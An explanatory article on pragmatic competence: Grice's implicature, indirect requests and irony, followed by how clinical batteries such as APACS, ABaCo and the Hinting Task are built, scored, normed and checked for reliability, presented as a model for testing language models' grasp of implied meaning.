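# Clinical Tests of Pragmatic Ability as a Template for Testing Language Models

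## What are implicature, indirect requests and context-dependent meaning?

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people use and understand language in context, including what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out and convey meaning that depends on context. Some people lose part of this ability after a brain injury and others never fully develop it, so speech-language pathologists and neuropsychologists have built standard tests to detect these problems. Since 2023, researchers have given some of these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tests draw on a few ideas that philosophers of language developed between the 1950s and the 1970s.

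The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* gives an example that introduces most of these ideas. Alan asks Barb, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and Barb replies, "I have to work." Any fluent English speaker would understand this as a no, even though Barb does not mention the party and a dictionary and a grammar book would not be enough to work out her answer. Her reply literally means that she has to work, but she also intends it to mean that she isn't going.

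In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice called this extra part an implicature. An implicature is something a speaker communicates without saying it, so the hearer must infer it.

### How a hearer gets from the words to the meaning

Grice started from the observation that talk is usually a joint activity. People in a conversation share some purpose, even if only to pass the time, and each expects the other to contribute to it. He called this expectation the cooperative principle, which requires speakers to say what the accepted purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle and gave each a parallel from practical work.

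- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. A mechanic who needs four screws does not expect a helper to hand over two, or six.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- **Relation:** be relevant. A cook in the middle of mixing a cake does not expect a good book.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

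As advice on conversation this is unremarkable. The maxims matter because hearers assume that speakers follow them, and keep assuming it when a remark seems on its face to break one. Grice set out a general pattern for the reasoning that results. Applied to Alan, it runs like this:

1. Barb has said that she has to work.
2. Taken literally, that is no answer to a question about a party, so she seems to have broken the maxim of relation.
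3. Alan has no reason to think that she has stopped cooperating.
4. Her reply is relevant after all if she thinks that work will keep her away from the party.
5. Barb knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from thinking it.
6. So she intends him to think, or is at least willing to let him think, that she is not going.

To work through these steps, Alan needs the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context (here, his own question), some background knowledge, and the assumption that Barb has all of this too. Changing any one of these can change the result. If Alan and Barb both know that Paul's party is an office function and that Barb is on the catering staff, step 4 is reversed, and "I have to work" means that she will be there.

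Hearers usually recognize an implicature automatically, and few are aware of reasoning their way to it. Grice required only that a hearer *could* work it out by argument, even if they actually grasp it by intuition. A correct answer on a test does not show how the hearer reached it.

Several of the steps concern what Barb thinks, and what she expects Alan to think she thinks. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others theory of mind. *Components of Social Communication*, a reference page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), adds that this ability includes understanding that other people's mental states may differ from one's own. On Grice's account, hearers use theory of mind to grasp an implicature, though researchers dispute whether they need it every time.

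Barb only seems to break a maxim, but Grice also described cases where the speaker really does break one. In one, someone who is asked where a friend lives replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The questioner needs more detail than that, and the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't guess, because guessing would break the maxim of quality. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this flouting a maxim, which means breaking it so openly that the reader looks for the reason.

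Some implicatures depend much less on the situation. "Some athletes smoke" ordinarily conveys that not all do, no matter who says it or where. The usual explanation is that a cooperative speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would have said so. Grice called such implicatures generalized, whereas Barb's is particularized because it depends on Alan's question.

That explanation has a well-known flaw. "Several athletes smoke" is also more informative than "Some athletes smoke", so the same reasoning predicts that "some" conveys "not several", which speakers hardly ever mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature treats this overgeneration as an unsolved problem. Test writers can therefore use the maxims to explain why an answer is right, but the answer key has to come from what competent speakers understand. Even then, an item may have more than one right answer. Grice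 noted that when several explanations restore the assumption of cooperation equally well, what the speaker implicates is correspondingly indefinite.

### Taking an implicature back

Barb can take back the implied no without contradicting herself by adding a few words: "I have to work. But I might be able to leave early." She can't take back what she literally said, because "I have to work, but I don't have to work" is incoherent. Grice called this property of implicatures cancellability, and it is one of the standard ways to tell an implicature from part of a sentence's meaning. "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is fine for the same reason, since "some" only implicates "not all".

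Context can cancel an implicature without any added words. If Alan had asked "What are you going to do today?", the same reply from Barb would have conveyed that she was going to work, and nothing about Paul.

The difference between saying something and implicating it also matters morally and legally. If Barb has no work to do, she has lied. If she does have to work but knows that she will be at the party anyway, she has misled Alan without saying anything false. This is why courts typically require witnesses to answer directly. Courtrooms also pose a problem for Grice's theory, because a defendant who answers a question about the robbery with "I took my mother to the hospital that day" conveys a denial even if nobody presumes that he is cooperating.

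Because implicatures can be cancelled, a test writer can put the same sentence in two contexts that call for different readings. A test-taker who has only learned to associate "I have to work" with "no" will get one of them wrong.

### Requests in disguise

So far Barb has been giving information, but people also use sentences to promise, warn, thank and ask for things. The philosopher John Austin called these actions speech acts. Cummings (2014), in *Pragmatic Disorders*, illustrates Austin's distinctions with the sentence "The river has burst its banks." The speaker describes a state of affairs, and by doing so may also be warning the neighbours. If they pack up and leave, the warning has had its effect.

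The form of a sentence often does not match the act the speaker performs with it. Suppose Barb is at her desk again, and Alan is playing loud music in the next room. If she puts her head round the door and says, "I have to work," she is using the same words to ask him to turn it down. This is an indirect request, a request phrased as something else. *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) describes the general case, in which the speaker means what the sentence says and also something more. Barb is telling Alan that she has to work, and she makes her request by telling him this.

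Indirect requests differ a good deal in how much the hearer has to infer. "Can you pass the salt?" requires little inference because it is a conventional English request. A request makes sense only if the hearer is able to comply, so asking about that ability has become a standard way of making the request. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) distinguishes two conventions here. The convention of means allows a speaker to request something by asking whether the hearer can do it, and the convention of form concerns the exact wording. Asking whether the hearer currently has "the ability to pass the salt" follows the convention of means but not the convention of form. The word "please" gives a rough test of whether a wording is idiomatic, because it fits easily into idiomatic versions ("Can you please pass the salt?") and sounds awkward in others.

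Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* uses "It's cold in here," which has no such habit behind it, as an example of a request that the speaker implicates. The words are a statement about temperature, and the hearer must infer that the speaker wants the window closed. Clark's example is "This soup needs salt." It works as a request only if both people know that they are at dinner, that the speaker has just tasted the soup and that the salt is within the hearer's reach. If a food critic says it over the phone, it is a complaint. Many requests fall between those that rely on habit and those that rely on inference. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Language as action* lists seven ways to get a window closed, from "May I ask you to close the window?" to "I'm cold" and "Did you forget the window?"

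Clark thinks people make requests indirectly mainly out of politeness. "Loan me $100" presumes an authority that friends do not have over each other, while "Can you loan me $100?" lets the friend refuse by saying they can't. Listeners often still answer the literal question. Clark reports that when a researcher named Munro asked 61 UCLA students whether they could tell him the time, 31 answered both the question and the request, with replies like "Yes, I can, it's six."

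Even conventional forms such as "Can you...?" depend on context, as a 2025 Italian study shows. In *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*, Orsini and Brunato wrote pairs of short scenes around the same sentence. In one pair, Fausto asks Margherita "Can you drive?", either because he is tired and wants her to drive or because she has a headache and he is checking that she is fit to. Twenty-one native speakers rated how plausible each reading was from 1 to 5.

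| Type of scene | Indirect reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional wording, context favours a hidden meaning | 4.64 | 2.57 |
| Same wording, context favours the plain question | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| No conventional wording | 4.22 | 3.33 |

In the middle row the raters were split, although the scenes were meant to lead them to the literal reading. Orsini and Brunato take this as support for the view that hearers often reach the indirect meaning without first working out the literal one. A more mundane explanation is that some of the scenes were ambiguous, since a man who asks a woman with a headache whether she can drive may well be hoping that she will. Under either explanation, conventional wording makes people much more likely to hear a request, so a test full of "Can you…?" items mostly measures familiarity with an idiom. Items like "It's cold in here" depend more on inference.

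Philosophers disagree about what counts as an indirect speech act. Someone who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may be suggesting that he quit, or may only be showing a hope that he will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* leans towards the second reading, and cites the philosopher Rod Bertolet for the more radical position that supposed indirect speech acts are never more than signs of what the speaker wants.

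### Irony and figurative language

Barb is still at her desk at midnight when she texts Alan, "Best night of my life." She is being ironic. If she had written "I'm drowning," she would have used a metaphor. Figurative language covers non-literal expressions such as metaphors, idioms like "hit the sack", and proverbs like "a stitch in time saves nine". Irony is also non-literal, and clinicians often test it alongside figurative language.

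Grice treated irony and metaphor as ways of flouting the maxim of quality. The speaker says something so plainly false that the hearer looks for a related thought that the speaker could sincerely hold. In irony, this is usually the opposite of what was said, while in metaphor it is based on some resemblance. The weakness of this account is that the hearer can infer from an obvious falsehood only that the speaker means something else, not what that is. If Alan has no idea what kind of night Barb has had, he can't even tell that she is joking.

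### When the inference fails

A man asks a friend whether she is going to a party, and she answers, "I have to work." He then asks sincerely, "Yes, but are you going to the party?" He understood her words and grammar but missed that she meant no. If this happens to him regularly, he may have a pragmatic impairment, which is difficulty understanding what others mean despite sound grammar and vocabulary. In *Clinical pragmatics*, Perkins uses the title term for the field that describes, explains, assesses and treats such difficulties in people with communication disorders.

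Cummings collects transcripts in which children miss what a speaker implies. A teacher asks a child about a television programme, "Can you tell me about it?" The child says "Yes" and nothing more. Another child, told to take a note to Mr. Smith's room, walks there and comes back still holding it. A nine-year-old boy with Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis on the autism spectrum, is shown a picture of a girl running along a muddy road in her best clothes. Her mother is calling out to her to remember what she is wearing. Asked what the mother means, the boy repeats her words, "You have your best clothes on."

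The opposite pattern also exists, and it is the better evidence that pragmatic competence is separate from grammar and vocabulary. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, may have very few words and still get their meaning across. When an examiner handed one such man a broken pencil and asked him to sign his name, he managed "No… pencil… pentil broke," which worked as an indirect request for another pencil. These are single cases chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

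Clinicians meet pragmatic impairment in several conditions:

- **Right-hemisphere stroke**, which damages the half of the brain that in most people does less of the work of grammar and vocabulary.
- **Traumatic brain injury**, from a fall or a road accident, for example.
- **Schizophrenia**, a psychiatric illness. Asked to explain the proverb about not putting all your eggs in one basket, one patient answered "Take rags to junk yard."
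- **Autism**, a developmental condition in which difficulty with idioms and hints is common.
- **Social (pragmatic) communication disorder**, which the American Psychiatric Association recognised as a diagnosis of its own in 2013.

Pragmatic difficulties may have different causes. Researchers have linked them both to weak theory of mind and to weak executive function, the planning and self-monitoring that guide behaviour, but Cummings describes the studies as too ad hoc to support firm conclusions. An odd reply is also not always a symptom, because norms for hinting and politeness vary between cultures. ASHA advises clinicians to judge people against the norms of their own community.

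A language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it answers questions and carries out tasks. People write to it much as they write to each other, with hints and half-finished requests, so it has to work out what they mean from the words and whatever context it has. Orsini and Brunato found that models coped relatively well with the conventional indirect forms, while their results on the others depended more on the size of the model. Suppose Barb lets an assistant built on such a model manage her invitations, and she replies to Paul's with "I have to work." The assistant should record a no. If she then adds that she might be able to leave early, it should change the no to a maybe. If it misses either step, Paul will plan for the wrong number of guests.

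## How do clinicians test whether someone understands implied meaning?

Clinicians have two ways to find out whether someone misses what other people imply. They can watch the person talk and note what goes wrong, or they can set tasks with fixed materials and standard rules for giving and scoring them. A fixed set of such tasks, used to detect and describe impairment, is called a clinical battery.

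Pragmatic batteries grew out of research on the right half of the brain, where neurologists from the 1960s on believed pragmatic abilities were located. Researchers later found pragmatic difficulties in other conditions, including neurodegenerative disease, but few clinics test for them. Arcara and Bambini (2016), in *A Test for the Assessment of Pragmatic Abilities and Cognitive Substrates (APACS)*, attribute this partly to language assessment's focus on grammar and vocabulary, and partly to the length of older pragmatic tests, which took about 90 minutes on average. Their battery, APACS, takes 35 to 40 minutes.

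### The six tasks of APACS

APACS is in Italian. The examiner gives the six tasks in a fixed order and scores most answers on the spot.

| Task | What the test-taker does | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Talks about family, home, work and daily routine | 0, 1 or 2 for each type of difficulty | 44 |
| Description | Describes ten photographs of everyday scenes | 0, 1 or 2 for each main element | 48 |
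| Narratives | Listens to six short stories and answers questions | 0 or 1 for content, 0 to 2 for explaining an expression | 56 |
| Figurative Language 1 | Picks the meaning of 15 expressions | 0 or 1 | 15 |
| Humor | Picks the funny ending to seven stories | 0 or 1 | 7 |
| Figurative Language 2 | Explains 15 expressions | 0, 1 or 2 | 30 |

The Interview comes first because conversation is the most natural way to begin. It lasts about five minutes, during which the examiner works through a checklist of communication difficulties. Each difficulty scores 0 if it is always present, 1 if it sometimes appears and 2 if it never does. Many entries correspond to breaches of Grice's maxims, such as saying too much or too little, changing the subject abruptly, or telling things in the wrong order. Others concern a flat tone of voice, loss of eye contact or a fixed expression. The checklist also includes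 errors of grammar and vocabulary because these hamper communication too, so a person whose only trouble is finding words will lose some points on a pragmatic test.

The photographs in the Description task show scenes such as a woman waiting at a bus station. The test-taker should mention the place, the people and what they are doing. The examiner gives 2 points for each element identified correctly, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for a miss.

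The Narratives task uses short stories that Arcara and Bambini modelled on real news articles, each four to eight sentences long. The examiner reads each story aloud and asks what it was about. Two to four yes/no questions follow, some about stated facts and others about implied ones. Each story also contains two non-literal expressions, which the test-taker has to explain.

Figurative Language 1 consists of five familiar idioms, five new metaphors and five common proverbs, each with a minimal context. The test-taker chooses among a correct interpretation, a literal one, and one unrelated to the meaning of the key word. The two wrong options, called distractors, attract particular kinds of error. Someone who picks the literal option has probably understood the words but not the figurative meaning. Someone who picks the unrelated option may have failed to understand the sentence at all, lost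 concentration, or guessed.

A different idiom task shows why the unrelated option is useful. *Rethinking the Neural Basis of Prosody and Non-literal Language*, a study of a bilingual person with extensive right-hemisphere damage, includes the item "She's biting more than she can chew". Both wrong answers are about eating, so a test-taker who guesses will choose a literal reading two times out of three and look like someone who takes idioms literally. The unrelated option in APACS avoids this problem. However, both kinds of error score 0, so the clinician has to check the answer sheet to tell them apart.

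The Humor task has the same structure. One wrong ending makes sense but isn't funny, and the other is a non sequitur. A person who follows the story but misses the joke will tend to choose the sensible ending. The non sequitur may appeal to someone who knows that a punchline should be surprising but can't fit the surprise to the story.

Figurative Language 2 has no answer options, so the test-taker has to put the meaning into words. A good account of the general meaning earns 2 points. An incomplete explanation, such as a concrete example without the general point, earns 1. A literal explanation or a mere paraphrase earns 0. For the proverb "Don't put all your eggs in one basket", "spread your risks" would get 2, "if you put all your savings into one company you could lose them" would get 1, and "the eggs will break if you drop the basket" would get 0. A person who does well on Figurative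 Language 1 and badly here may understand the expressions but have trouble explaining them.

To combine the tasks, the examiner converts each score to a proportion of its maximum. The production score is the average for Interview and Description, the comprehension score is the average for the other four tasks, and the total is the mean of these two scores. Tasks that are averaged together therefore have equal weight, however many points each carries. One of the seven Humor items is worth about 3.6 percent of the comprehension score, while one point in Narratives is worth about 0.45 percent.

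The composite scores can also hide differences between a person's abilities. Montemurro, Mondini and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatic Language Disorder in Parkinson's Disease*, gave APACS to 47 patients and 45 healthy people. The patients did worse on the production tasks and on the story and joke tasks, but not significantly worse on figurative language.

The main limitation of APACS for studying implied meaning is that it does not vary context. Arcara and Bambini left out role play and changes to the setting of a remark because these methods are still controversial. In Figurative Language 1, the non-literal reading is always correct, so a test-taker who avoided the literal option would be choosing between two answers instead of three. None of the six tasks centres on indirect requests, so a patient could do well on APACS and still not recognise "It's cold" as a request to close the window.

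### Film clips, gestures and an invented language

The Assessment Battery for Communication (ABaCo), from a research group in Turin, is broader and takes longer. Boldi, Gabbatore and Bosco (2025), in *Large Language Models as Coders of Pragmatic Competence in Healthy Aging*, used a 172-item version that takes about 90 minutes, with 100 film clips of 20 to 25 seconds and 72 live exchanges between examiner and test-taker. Angeleri, Gabbatore and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment Battery for Communication (ABaCo)*, count 180 items, including 108 clips.

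The items fall into five scales. On the linguistic scale, the test-taker watches two actors talk and interprets what one of them said. In one comprehension item from *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts*, a study of children, the examiner asks what a girl in the clip was trying to tell a boy. In production items, the clip stops early and the test-taker supplies the next line. The remarks include direct and indirect sincere statements, lies, and irony.

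The extralinguistic scale does the same with gestures alone. *Neural-level associations of non-verbal pragmatic comprehension in young Finnish autistic adults* describes two clips that the battery classes as requests. In one, a man holds out a tray of chocolates with a questioning look. In the other, a man rubs his hands up and down his arms, presumably the gestural equivalent of saying "It's cold in here."

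In the comprehension clips on the paralinguistic scale, the actors speak an invented language, so the test-taker can rely only on tone of voice and facial expression. In some clips on the context scale, someone says something irrelevant, ambiguous, uninformative or rude, and the test-taker has to identify the problem and explain it. The conversational scale is a four-to-six-minute chat on two topics, during which the examiner checks whether the test-taker stays on topic and takes turns.

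Raters score the answers 0 or 1 from video recordings, which takes some judgement. Boldi and colleagues give two examples. In one clip, a boy named Luca has hidden his skateboard and doesn't want his mother to find out. She asks what the noise was, and the test-taker must say what he could reply. One person suggested saying nothing, or saying that he had heard it too and didn't know what it was. This earned the point because the task was to deceive the mother. In a live item, the examiner says, "Order me to stop asking you questions." The answer "Stop asking questions, please" scored 0 because the item required a command and the rater took the reply to be a polite request.

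For irony and deceit, the rater judges comprehension in steps. Suppose someone who was bored by a book says, "It's a really interesting book." The rater decides whether the test-taker understands what the speaker said (the expressed content), notices that she doesn't mean it (the violation), and can tell why she said it (the purpose). In *Communicative-Pragmatic Treatment in Schizophrenia*, a study of group therapy, the test-taker gets the item's single point only by passing every step. Someone who sees that the remark is insincere but can't explain why the speaker made it therefore scores 0, the same as someone who takes it at face value. Clinicians can tell these two cases apart if they keep a separate mark for each step. Boldi and colleagues did this and got 2,054 marks from 1,170 answers.

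Many clinics can't spare ninety minutes, so ABaCo also comes in two shorter versions of 68 items each, which take about 45 minutes according to *Enhancing Pragmatic Communication in Healthy Aging*. They differ in content but are equally difficult, so a clinician can use one before therapy and the other afterwards without the patient remembering the answers. Remote testing also seems to work. In *Assessing communicative-pragmatic ability in telehealth* (Traetta, Gabbatore and colleagues, 2025), 15 autistic adolescents who took the test online scored much like 15 others who took it in person, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups that small.

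### Tests of hints and indirect requests

Indirect requests are only a small part of ABaCo, but they make up the entire Hinting Task. Corcoran, Mercer and Frith published the task in 1995, and it has become one of the most common measures of theory of mind in schizophrenia research. The examiner reads out ten short scenes that each end with a hint. In one, Patsy gets off a train with three heavy suitcases and says to John, who is standing behind her, "Gosh! These suitcases are a nuisance." The test-taker has to say what she means. A correct answer earns 2 points. If the answer is wrong, the examiner adds a more obvious hint, and a correct answer then earns 1 point. The maximum score is 20.

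Scores depend on which answers count as correct. Klein, Springfield and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring mentalizing*, scored the same answers under two sets of rules. The original rules give full marks to any answer saying that Patsy would like help with her suitcases. A stricter set, from a project that looked for good measures of social cognition for clinical trials, requires the test-taker to say that she wants John to help carry them. The stricter rules lowered the average scores and greatly reduced the number of perfect ones. They also fit Searle's account of indirect speech acts better, because a request is made of another person, and the original rules accept answers that mention only Patsy's wish.

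Under either set of rules, the examiner's question helps the test-taker. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, describes another scene that ends with a girl telling her father, shortly before her birthday, that she loves dogs. The question is, "What does Rebecca really mean when she says this?" The test-taker can infer from the word "really" that there is a hidden meaning to look for. The examiner's voice can also provide clues. In *Validation of the Brazilian version of the Hinting Task*, examiners read the stories aloud with appropriate intonation.

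The Montreal battery, usually called MEC after its French title, *Protocole Montréal d'Évaluation de la Communication*, mixes hints with plain remarks. The plain remarks are control items that catch people who see hints everywhere, which the Hinting Task can't do. *Are Verbal Fluency and Nonliteral Language Comprehension Deficits Related to Depressive Symptoms*, a study of Parkinson's disease, includes one item of each type. In the hint, John is listening to music in his bedroom, and his father says, "John, your door is open." In the plain remark, Mr. Larsen is printing a document at work and tells his secretary, "This printer is very efficient," meaning only that he likes the printer. The examiner asks what the speaker means in both cases.

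*Exploring Pragmatic Deficits in Relation to Theory of Mind and Executive Functions*, a study of right-hemisphere stroke, used a Greek test built on this model. The test has 20 items, ten of which contain an indirect request, and each item is scored from 0 to 2. The researchers wrote new stories to suit Greek social habits, since a hint that is obvious to people in Montreal may not be obvious to Greeks.

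The version of MEC that *Pragmatic and executive functions in traumatic brain injury and right brain damage* describes also includes a ten-minute conversation, which the examiner records and rates out of 34, and a story that the examiner reads aloud and the test-taker retells. MEC's metaphor task combines the two formats of APACS. In *Metaphorical expressions originating from human senses*, a person first explains each of 20 metaphors and chooses among three options only if the explanation fails, so the clinician can see whether someone who can't explain a metaphor still recognises its meaning.

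Cordonier, Champagne-Lavau and Fossard published a short French test in 2024, the IRRI-C, which covers indirect requests and irony together.

The wording of a request can make a test misleading. *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts* describes an early study by Paul and Cohen, in which autistic participants coped well with "Can you colour this circle blue?" but had problems with "I'll be sad unless you colour this circle blue". The second sentence is hard to parse, and hardly anyone would use it to ask for a blue circle. Other adults also struggle with such sentences, so the participants' difficulty is not clear evidence of a pragmatic deficit.

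### Separating implicature from grammar and vocabulary

Wilson and Bishop (2019), in *If you catch my drift*, argue that many pragmatic tests do not isolate the ability to infer meaning from context. Scores on the best-known tests correlate highly with scores for grammar and vocabulary, and several of the tests concern politeness and social rules more than inference. Wilson and Bishop therefore wrote a test that keeps the language as easy as possible, so that only the inference is hard.

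The test consists of 57 cartoon clips of about eight seconds each. One character speaks, usually to ask a yes/no question, and another replies in six to eight simple words. The test-taker then has five seconds to press a key for "yes", "no" or "don't know". There are four kinds of item:

- In 27 items the reply answers the question only by implicature. "Could you hear what the police said?" "There were lots of trains going past." The correct answer is no.
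- In ten items the reply is explicit. "Did you see the policemen earlier on?" "I saw them standing on the platform." These check that the person can follow the language and the task.
- In ten items the reply leaves the matter open, and "don't know" is correct.
- In ten items the first character makes a statement instead of asking a question, and the reply implies something about it.

The 37 implicature items make up the main score, and the ten explicit items form a separate control score. A person who fails both has a problem with language, attention or the procedure, so their main score is weak evidence about their pragmatic competence. The adults in the study answered about 95 percent of the explicit items correctly.

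Some items have "don't know" as the correct answer so that people who miss an implicature will be willing to choose it on other items. The noise of the trains doesn't strictly prove that the woman missed what the police said, so someone who is insensitive to implicature may well feel that the question has no answer and choose "don't know", which is in effect the literal distractor. If "don't know" were never correct, that person might suspect as much and guess yes or no instead.

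These are implicatures of the same kind as Barb's "I have to work", and the format tests little else. However, the test contains no requests or irony, and the test-taker never has to say anything.

### Watching people talk

Clinicians can also assess pragmatic ability by observing ordinary conversation instead of using test items. Prutting and Kirchner's Pragmatic Protocol lists some thirty behaviours, from turn-taking to eye contact, and the clinician judges each one appropriate or inappropriate after watching about 15 minutes of conversation. Arcara and Bambini drew on it for the checklist in their Interview.

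Other checklists rely on people who know the person well. One is the Pragmatics Profile of the CELF-5 (Clinical Evaluation of Language Fundamentals, fifth edition), a widely used American language test for children and young people. The clinician uses information from parents or teachers to rate how often the child shows each skill, on a four-point scale from never to always, and the child doesn't perform any task. The skills include conversational routines, asking for and giving information, and using gesture and facial expression.

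Checklists of this kind draw on months of experience with the child at home and in class, which a clinician cannot reproduce in an hour. They can also reveal problems that a test misses. A child may explain every hint correctly in a quiet room, when an adult asks what each speaker means, but still miss hints at home, where nobody points them out.

Observation shows what a person does but not why. Wilson and Bishop give the example of someone whose replies don't follow from what the other person has said. The person may have a pragmatic difficulty in working out what is relevant, but they may also be uninterested, anxious, slow to find words, or stuck on a favourite subject. A structured task can separate some of these causes because the examiner chooses the remark, knows what it implies and can add control items.

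Clinicians combine reports of everyday communication with direct tests. If a teacher reports that a girl ignores hints, and she also fails the hint items while passing the controls, the evidence for a pragmatic impairment is fairly good. If she passes both sets of items, the clinician should look for another explanation, such as poor attention in a noisy class. Arcara and Bambini also advise testing grammar, vocabulary, executive function and social cognition alongside APACS. A child's age matters as well. ASHA places the ability to infer indirect meanings at three to four years and the use of indirect requests at four to five, but warns that cultural and linguistic background can shift these ages.

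### One item in detail

The following item is invented and does not come from any published test. The examiner reads it aloud.

*Nina is lying on the sofa with her leg in plaster. Her brother Tom gets up to go to the kitchen. Nina says to him, "My glass is empty." What does Nina mean?*

The test-taker first answers freely. Saying that Nina wants Tom to bring her a drink earns 2 points. Mentioning her need but not the request, as in "She's thirsty", earns 1, and anything else earns 0. Anyone who scores less than 2 then sees four options. Choosing the correct one raises a 0 to a 1 but leaves a 1 unchanged.

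| Option | Type | What a clinician could learn from this choice |
|---|---|---|
| She wants Tom to bring her something to drink. | Correct | The person recognises the request but may have trouble explaining it |
| She is telling Tom that there is nothing in her glass. | Literal distractor | The person understands the words and goes no further, as in pragmatic impairment |
| She is accusing Tom of finishing her drink. | Wrong intention | The person looks for a hidden meaning but doesn't use the scene to find it |
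| She needs a new pair of glasses. | Unrelated distractor | The person may have misheard, lost concentration or guessed |

The accusation is one of the options because people can read too much into a remark as well as too little. Nothing in the scene suggests that Tom drank from the glass. A patient who repeatedly chose such options would need different help from one who repeatedly chose the literal option, even if their total scores were the same.

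The item also needs a second version in which the same sentence is not a request. *A science teacher asks the pupils what is in the glass on each of their desks. Nina says, "My glass is empty."* Here the literal option is correct. A person has to use the context to pass both versions, because someone who always looks for a request will fail this one and someone who always answers literally will fail the original.

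A clinician would want ten or more such pairs, because anyone can mishear a single sentence. Some healthy people would say "She's thirsty" and consider the question answered, so a score of 1 on this item can't count as a sign of impairment until someone has measured how many healthy people do this.

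## What does a clinical score say about a person?

Suppose a patient scores 22 out of 30 on Figurative Language 2, the APACS task in which people explain idioms, metaphors and proverbs in their own words. This score probably indicates a problem, because healthy people average almost 28, even though 73 percent would be a respectable mark in most school exams. A clinician can know this only if someone has already given the test to healthy people and recorded their scores. The distribution of this reference group's scores makes up the test's norms, and the cut-off is the score below which a performance counts as impaired.

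### From a raw score to a judgement

Arcara and Bambini collected the APACS norms from 119 Italian adults with no illness likely to affect their thinking. The 65 women and 54 men were aged 19 to 89 and had between 5 and 23 years of education. Age, education or both made a difference on five of the six tasks. Older people tended to score lower and better-educated people higher. Sex made no detectable difference on any task.

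If a clinician compared every patient with the average of the whole group, many healthy 80-year-olds with little schooling would look impaired, and a young graduate could lose a good deal of ability before anyone noticed. One solution is to divide the reference group into bands by age and education, but 119 people don't go far when divided like this. Arcara and Bambini instead used regression, a statistical method that fits a formula for predicting one quantity from others. For Figurative Language 2 the formula is:

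expected score = 26.95 − (0.05 × age) + (0.22 × years of education)

For a 50-year-old with 13 years of education, this gives 26.95 − 2.5 + 2.86, or about 27.3 out of 30.

The clinician also needs to know how much healthy people's scores vary around their expected scores. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 3.32 points for the raw scores on this task. Age and education account for about 24 percent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the standard deviation around the expected score is 3.32 × √0.76, or about 2.9 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, 5 percent of healthy people would score more than 1.645 standard deviations, or 4.8 points, below their expected score. The cutoff for this 50-year-old is therefore about 22.5. The same calculation gives quite different cutoffs for other people.

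| Person | Expected score | Approximate 5 percent line |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, 18 years of education | 29.7 | 24.9 |
| Aged 50, 13 years of education | 27.3 | 22.5 |
| Aged 80, 5 years of education | 24.1 | 19.3 |

A score of 22 is therefore low for the first two people and unremarkable for the third.

These lines are only rough. The official cut-offs are in the supplement to Arcara and Bambini's paper. They use a method by Crawford and Garthwaite that also allows for uncertainty in the formula, which grows towards the extremes of age and education. A bell curve also fits these scores badly, because most people score near the top and a few score far below (the lowest healthy score was 16). The true 5 percent line is therefore probably a little lower than the table's.

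The formula has more data behind it for some people than for others. Only five participants were in the oldest group, aged 80 to 89, and all 21 participants aged 30 or under had at least 13 years of education. The expected score for a 25-year-old who left school at 14 therefore depends on the assumption, untested in this sample, that schooling makes as much difference at 25 as it does at 60.

The 5 percent cut-off is a convention, and one healthy person in twenty will fall below it. The chance of a false alarm rises when a test has several cut-offs, and APACS has one for each of its six tasks. If the tasks were unrelated, about 26 percent of healthy people would fall below at least one cut-off (1 − 0.95⁶). The tasks are related, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. One low score out of six is therefore weak evidence of impairment, and a clinician would want to see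 a low total or several low scores that make sense together.

### How much a score varies by chance

The patient who scored 22 might have scored 24 on another day. The consistency of a test's results is called its reliability, and Arcara and Bambini measured it in two ways. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items within a task agree with each other. It is near 0 if a person's answer to one item doesn't help predict their other answers, and near 1 if all the items rank people in the same way. The retest correlation measures whether people who do well the first time also do well the second time. To calculate it, they had 19 of the participants take APACS again after two weeks.

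| Task | Maximum | Median | Lowest healthy score | Alpha | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 44 | 44 | 39 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Description | 48 | 48 | 43 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Narratives | 56 | 54 | 46 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Figurative Language 1 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Humor | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Figurative Language 2 | 30 | 28 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Arcara and Bambini describe alphas of 0.60 to 0.70 as acceptable. That is fair for research on groups, but textbooks often recommend about 0.90 when a decision about one person depends on the score. The typical error in a single score is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). For Figurative Language 2, this is 1.2 points using the retest figure for reliability and 1.8 points using alpha, so a patient who scores one point below the cut-off is not very different from one who scores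 one point above it.

Arcara and Bambini attribute the low test-retest correlation for Narratives (0.19) to practice and to the fact that the 19 participants, who averaged almost 17 years of education, had scored close to the maximum the first time. The average rose by about 1.5 points on the second attempt, presumably because people remembered the stories. Only those who had started lower had room to improve, so the ranking from the first session largely disappeared. A correlation depends on differences between people, and these participants' first scores hardly differed.

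The excellent test-retest correlation of 0.94 for Figurative Language 1 deserves some suspicion. The published averages imply that only one of the 19 people changed their score, and by a single point. When nearly everyone gets full marks twice, the correlation depends on the two or three people who don't.

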